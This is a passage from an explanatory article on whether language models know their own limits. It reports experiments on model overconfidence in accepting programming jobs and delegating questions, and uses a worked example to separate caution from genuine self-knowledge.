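Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. The researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices, which makes the test easier to pass than one that fixed the right choices in advance. But the result shows a connection between the models' reported confidence and their choices.

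The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from their failures. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the jobs, as would a model that judged its own ability perfectly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it is larger. After repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

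In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnets' confidence rose quickly on problems they would eventually solve, which at first helped to distinguish those problems from the ones they would fail. Their confidence then slowly rose on the latter too. Models trained to reason step by step did no better than the rest. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so later models may do better.

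### Self-knowledge or caution?

A model's choices can show that information about its limits reaches the process that decides what it does, which its reports can't show. A judge might say "I overrate long answers" because it has read this about AI judges, then go on accepting its own verdicts on long answers. If it instead sends the doubtful ones to a person, information about the bias is affecting its decisions. Choices are also harder to copy from text the model has read, because little of that text is likely to cover which questions this particular model should pass to a particular teammate.

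But a model can make good choices without knowing anything about itself. In the programming game, the models that earned more did so mainly by declining more jobs, and hardly improved at telling which ones they could do. Here is an invented example with 100 jobs, of which the model can do 50. Half the jobs look easy to it, and it can do 35 of those but only 15 of the others:

| What the model accepts | Successes | Failures | Profit |
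|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Half the jobs, at random | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| Only the jobs that look easy | 35 | 15 | $20 |

Caution combined with a rough sense of difficulty can explain the higher profits. Caution alone can't, because declining jobs at random earns nothing. The model in the bottom row is no better than the one in the top row at recognising jobs it can do; it has only become less willing to take risks. The jobs that look easy may also be easy for every model, in which case the model needs no information about itself to pick them out.

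Models can also be cautious or bold for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the Delegate Game, some models delegated too many questions to their teammate and others too few. Much the same happened when the models had no teammate but could skip questions. Ackerman suggests these tendencies come partly from the training that gives a model its personality.

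Training could teach the example judge a similar habit. If its developers rewarded it for sending close calls to a person whenever the longer answer was winning, it would act exactly like a judge that knew about its bias. One way to tell the two apart is to change the situation so that the habit no longer makes sense. In the earlier example with twenty checked verdicts, the judge expected 25% of its verdicts to be wrong, and a missed error cost $5, so a $1 review was worth paying for. If a review cost $2 instead, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 40%. A judge that used its 25% estimate would then stop sending every verdict for review, while one with only the habit would continue.
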